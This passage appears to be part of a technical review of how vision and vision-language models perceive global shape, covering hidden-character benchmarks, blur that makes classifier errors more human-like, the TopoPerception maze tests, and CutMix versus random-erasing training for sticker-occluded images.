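The 11 models in the HC-Bench study date from 2025 or earlier. *SMSP* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models on letters, digits and Chinese characters hidden in scenes. Each model received the original picture and three copies without the fine detail, shrunk to 10%, 20% and 40% of the original width and centred on a white canvas of the original size.

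| Model | Plain characters (%) | Hidden characters (%) | Hidden characters, with filtered copies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.1 | 3.3 | 50.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5 | 3.5 | 41.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9 | 5.2 | 56.6 |
| GLM-4.5V | 95.3 | 4.9 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.2 | 3.8 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97.7 | 4.4 | 82.4 |

Ten people recognised 99.0% of the hidden characters without any filtering. Prompting the models to imagine squinting or standing further away had little effect, and none scored above 6.1%. There appear to be no published results for models released later in 2026, or for models that can resize a picture themselves. A model that can resize pictures would have to detect that the picture needs shrinking, which is a different ability from recognising the characters once it is shrunk.

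Shrinking an image simultaneously removes detail, makes the hidden shape smaller and usually reduces the number of tokens. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) makes a similar point about zooming in. It examines 2,753 errors that three families of vision-language models corrected after a zoom. The models more often needed a better rendering of pixels they already had than new pixels.

Tu and colleagues' experiments help to separate the effects of these changes. Their method nearly tripled the input, from 1,023 tokens to 2,949, so having fewer tokens can't explain the improvement. They also tested filtering and shrinking separately on Qwen3-VL-8B. Its accuracy on large characters, in scenes or in patterns of visual noise, was below 3% without the method, 31.8% with shrinking alone, 42.8% with filtering alone and 77.2% with the full method. Filtering leaves the characters at their original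 size, so its result is the best evidence that fine detail itself stops models from recognising the larger shape.

The filter also has to suit the size of the hidden shape. With only the most heavily filtered copy, Qwen3-VL-8B recognised 76% of large characters but 47% of small ones. With only the mildest copy, it recognised 15% of large characters and 88% of small ones. Filtering also removes detail that models need for other tasks. On MMStar, a test of general questions about images, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 25.5% when the model received only the filtered copies, but only to 68.0% when it also received the original.

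### Blur makes errors more like people's

Hidden pictures test whether a model can find a large shape, but not whether removing detail makes it succeed and fail on the same images as people. Researchers had found that Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier, made unusually human-like errors, and thought learning to generate images might be the reason. But Imagen also shrinks each input to 64 by 64 pixels, so Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, shrank or blurred the images for ordinary classifiers without retraining them.

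They used an older collection of distorted photographs, drawings and cue-conflict images. People had seen each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise. The table shows the results for a CLIP-trained ViT-H, including its shape share on the cue-conflict images.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape share (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96 | 72 |
| ViT-H, original images | 0.28 | 60 | 78 |
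| ViT-H, shrunk to 64 pixels | 0.35 | 91 | 75 |
| ViT-H, blurred | 0.37 | 96 | 72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99 | 71 |

Blurring closed more than half of the gap in error consistency between ViT-H and people, but lowered accuracy by 6 points. Shrinking acted mainly as another kind of blur, because the images were enlarged again afterward. Most other models also became more consistent with people under moderate blur, but stronger blur eventually reversed the gain.

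Wolff and colleagues explain the effect through human contrast sensitivity, which describes how faint stripes of a given width can be before people stop seeing them. The optics of the eye, the spacing of its light-sensitive cells and later processing all make very narrow stripes harder to see. When an image appears only briefly, sensitivity shifts further towards wide stripes. The best blur for ViT-H closely matches human sensitivity for images shown for 200 milliseconds. Filtering images with the human sensitivity curve itself gave an error consistency of 0.365, about the same as the blur. The blur may therefore make a model more human-like by giving it roughly the information that people had.

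The higher shape share is weaker evidence that a network uses the whole picture, because removing texture can raise it without making the network any better at relating distant parts of an image. ResNet-101, an older convolutional network, reached a shape share of 80% with a slightly stronger blur and no retraining.

Part of the gain in error consistency may be mathematical, because the blur lowered ViT-H's accuracy to exactly the human average, and error consistency can be higher when accuracies match. However, random extra errors would have lowered the consistency, so the errors added by the blur must have fallen disproportionately on images people also found difficult.

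It is unclear whether the same blur would make errors on LAION-C more human-like. The students tested on LAION-C had 2.5 seconds per image, so a filter that matches human vision at 200 milliseconds would probably remove information they could use.

### Global structure that depends on small gaps

A hidden word remains readable after blurring because its strokes are large, but other global properties depend on small details anywhere in the picture. For example, two points in a maze may be connected only through a single narrow gap. Blurring could close the gap and change the correct answer.

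*TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025) tested global perception with three types of maze-like patterns. The types differ in topology, meaning properties such as connectedness and the number of holes, which stay the same when a shape is stretched or bent. No small region of a pattern is enough to identify its type. A program generated the patterns from random networks of connected points, so models couldn't rely on familiar objects. The question and its five possible answers were always the same, and two of the answers were never correct.

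The researchers tested seven vision-language models on 300 patterns at the easiest level, 100 of each type. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time among all five answers and 33.3% of the time among only the three valid ones.

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24.3 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 |
| o4-mini | 19.7 |
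| o3 | 12.0 |

Each model gave its most common answers about equally often for all three types, so the pattern had little or no influence on the answer. o3 scored low because it very often gave an answer that was never correct. Within each company's group, the models with stronger reasoning scored lower, but guessing and a preference for certain answers could have produced all seven scores. The ranking is therefore little evidence about whether reasoning harms perception.

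Zhou and colleagues suspect that the image network loses the global structure when it turns the picture into tokens. Their test can't confirm this because it measures only the final answer. The image network might preserve that structure while the language model fails to use it. Researchers could check by training a simple classifier on the image network's output to identify the three types. If it succeeded on new patterns, the problem would lie later in the system.

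Image size could also matter. The easiest patterns are only 29 by 29 pixels, and Zhou and colleagues don't describe enlarging them. A vision transformer with 14-pixel tokens would divide such an image into about four tokens, each containing many separate paths. The researchers also give no human scores, and people might need to trace the paths one by one.

TopoPerception tests whether a model can trace a path. This differs from recognising the shape in a hidden picture, which the models do once the detail is gone, and from recognising an animal formed by large pieces in a visual anagram. A model could do both of those and still fail to trace a path, so the poor TopoPerception scores don't show that a model can't recognise a fish beneath stickers.

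### Training with erased or pasted patches

Blurring changes the image but not the model. Researchers can instead train the model on partly covered images. Two common methods do this but label the images differently.

In random erasing, a program fills a rectangle with a plain colour or random noise and keeps the original label. The network has to recognise the fish from whatever remains. In CutMix, the program fills the rectangle with a piece of another training photograph and divides the label according to area:

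label = (1 − *r*) × (class of the original photograph) + *r* × (class of the pasted piece)

where *r* is the share of the image that the pasted piece covers. The table shows the labels for a fish photograph with 30% of its area covered. The last row is the further training that Li and colleagues gave their reference model in LAION-C, which kept the original label.

| Training method | What covers the fish | Label |
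|---|---|---|
| Random erasing | Plain colour or noise | 100% fish |
| CutMix | Part of a dog photograph | 70% fish, 30% dog |
| Training on sticker images | Pieces of many photographs | 100% fish |

CutMix trains a network to predict the label of a pasted piece's source photograph, even if the piece contains only grass from the dog photograph. Random erasing doesn't do this, but it also doesn't teach a network to ignore a realistic picture of something else. Only the sticker training in the last row teaches this directly.

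A network that had learned the CutMix rule perfectly would still often classify LAION-C images correctly. At level 3, about 13% of the image is still fish and water. If about 10% of the stickers are dogs, they fill about 9% of the image, so the network would still choose "fish". At level 4, the original photograph falls to about 5% of the image and dogs rise to about 10%, so the network would choose "dog" if the probabilities of all breeds were added together. If all the stickers came from a single wrong class, the network would choose that class as early as level 2, where stickers cover 64% of the image.

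CutMix could also help, because it trains networks to recognise objects from incomplete views and to separate two sources within one image. The existing LAION-C scores don't show which effect is stronger, since the networks also differ in size, data and other parts of their training. A fair test would train the same network once with CutMix, once with random erasing, and once with pasted pieces but the original label. The third version should predict the sticker's class least often. If the CutMix version predicted it more often than the random-erasing version, CutMix's labelling of pasted pieces would be part of the reason networks follow stickers.

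### What blur should do to stickers

The blur that worked best for ViT-H has a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels, so it averages over an effective area of about 4π × 2.5² = 79 pixels, less than a third of a sticker. It would smooth the fur inside a dog sticker but leave the sticker as a patch of colour. A blur with a standard deviation of 16 pixels would average over about 3,200 pixels, the area of 13 stickers. It would mix the stickers together but leave only about 16 distinct regions in the whole image.

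A rough calculation shows when the fish might stand out from the water by colour. Suppose that fish and water differ in colour about as much as one sticker typically differs from another. Then:

visibility = *v* × √*n* ÷ √(1 − *v*)

Here *v* is the share of the photograph still visible, and *n* is the number of sticker-sized areas that the blur averages, taken as 1 for the weaker blur. A result below 1 means that random differences between stickers are larger than the remaining difference between fish and water.

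| Level | Visible share (%) | Visibility, weak blur | Visibility, strong blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

At levels 1 and 2, strong blur should show roughly where the fish is, but a smudge in a grid of about 16 regions is rarely enough to tell a fish from a boat. Weak blur seems more promising because it would reduce the misleading texture while keeping some of the fish's outline, which is still visible in fairly long stretches at these levels. Any benefit should be easiest to see at level 2, because strong models may already be nearly perfect at level 1. From level 3 onwards, neither blur is likely to help much, and even weak blur would mix the remaining scraps of fish with the surrounding stickers.

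Hidden pictures and Mosaic images both keep their coarse layout under the detail, so blurring should help more with Mosaic images than with dense stickers.

The experiment needs a control, because blur could also help by softening the stickers' borders. Researchers could blur two versions of each level 2 image, one with ordinary stickers and one with plain grey squares in the same places. If blur raised accuracy with the stickers but not with the grey squares, the detail inside the stickers must have caused some of the errors.
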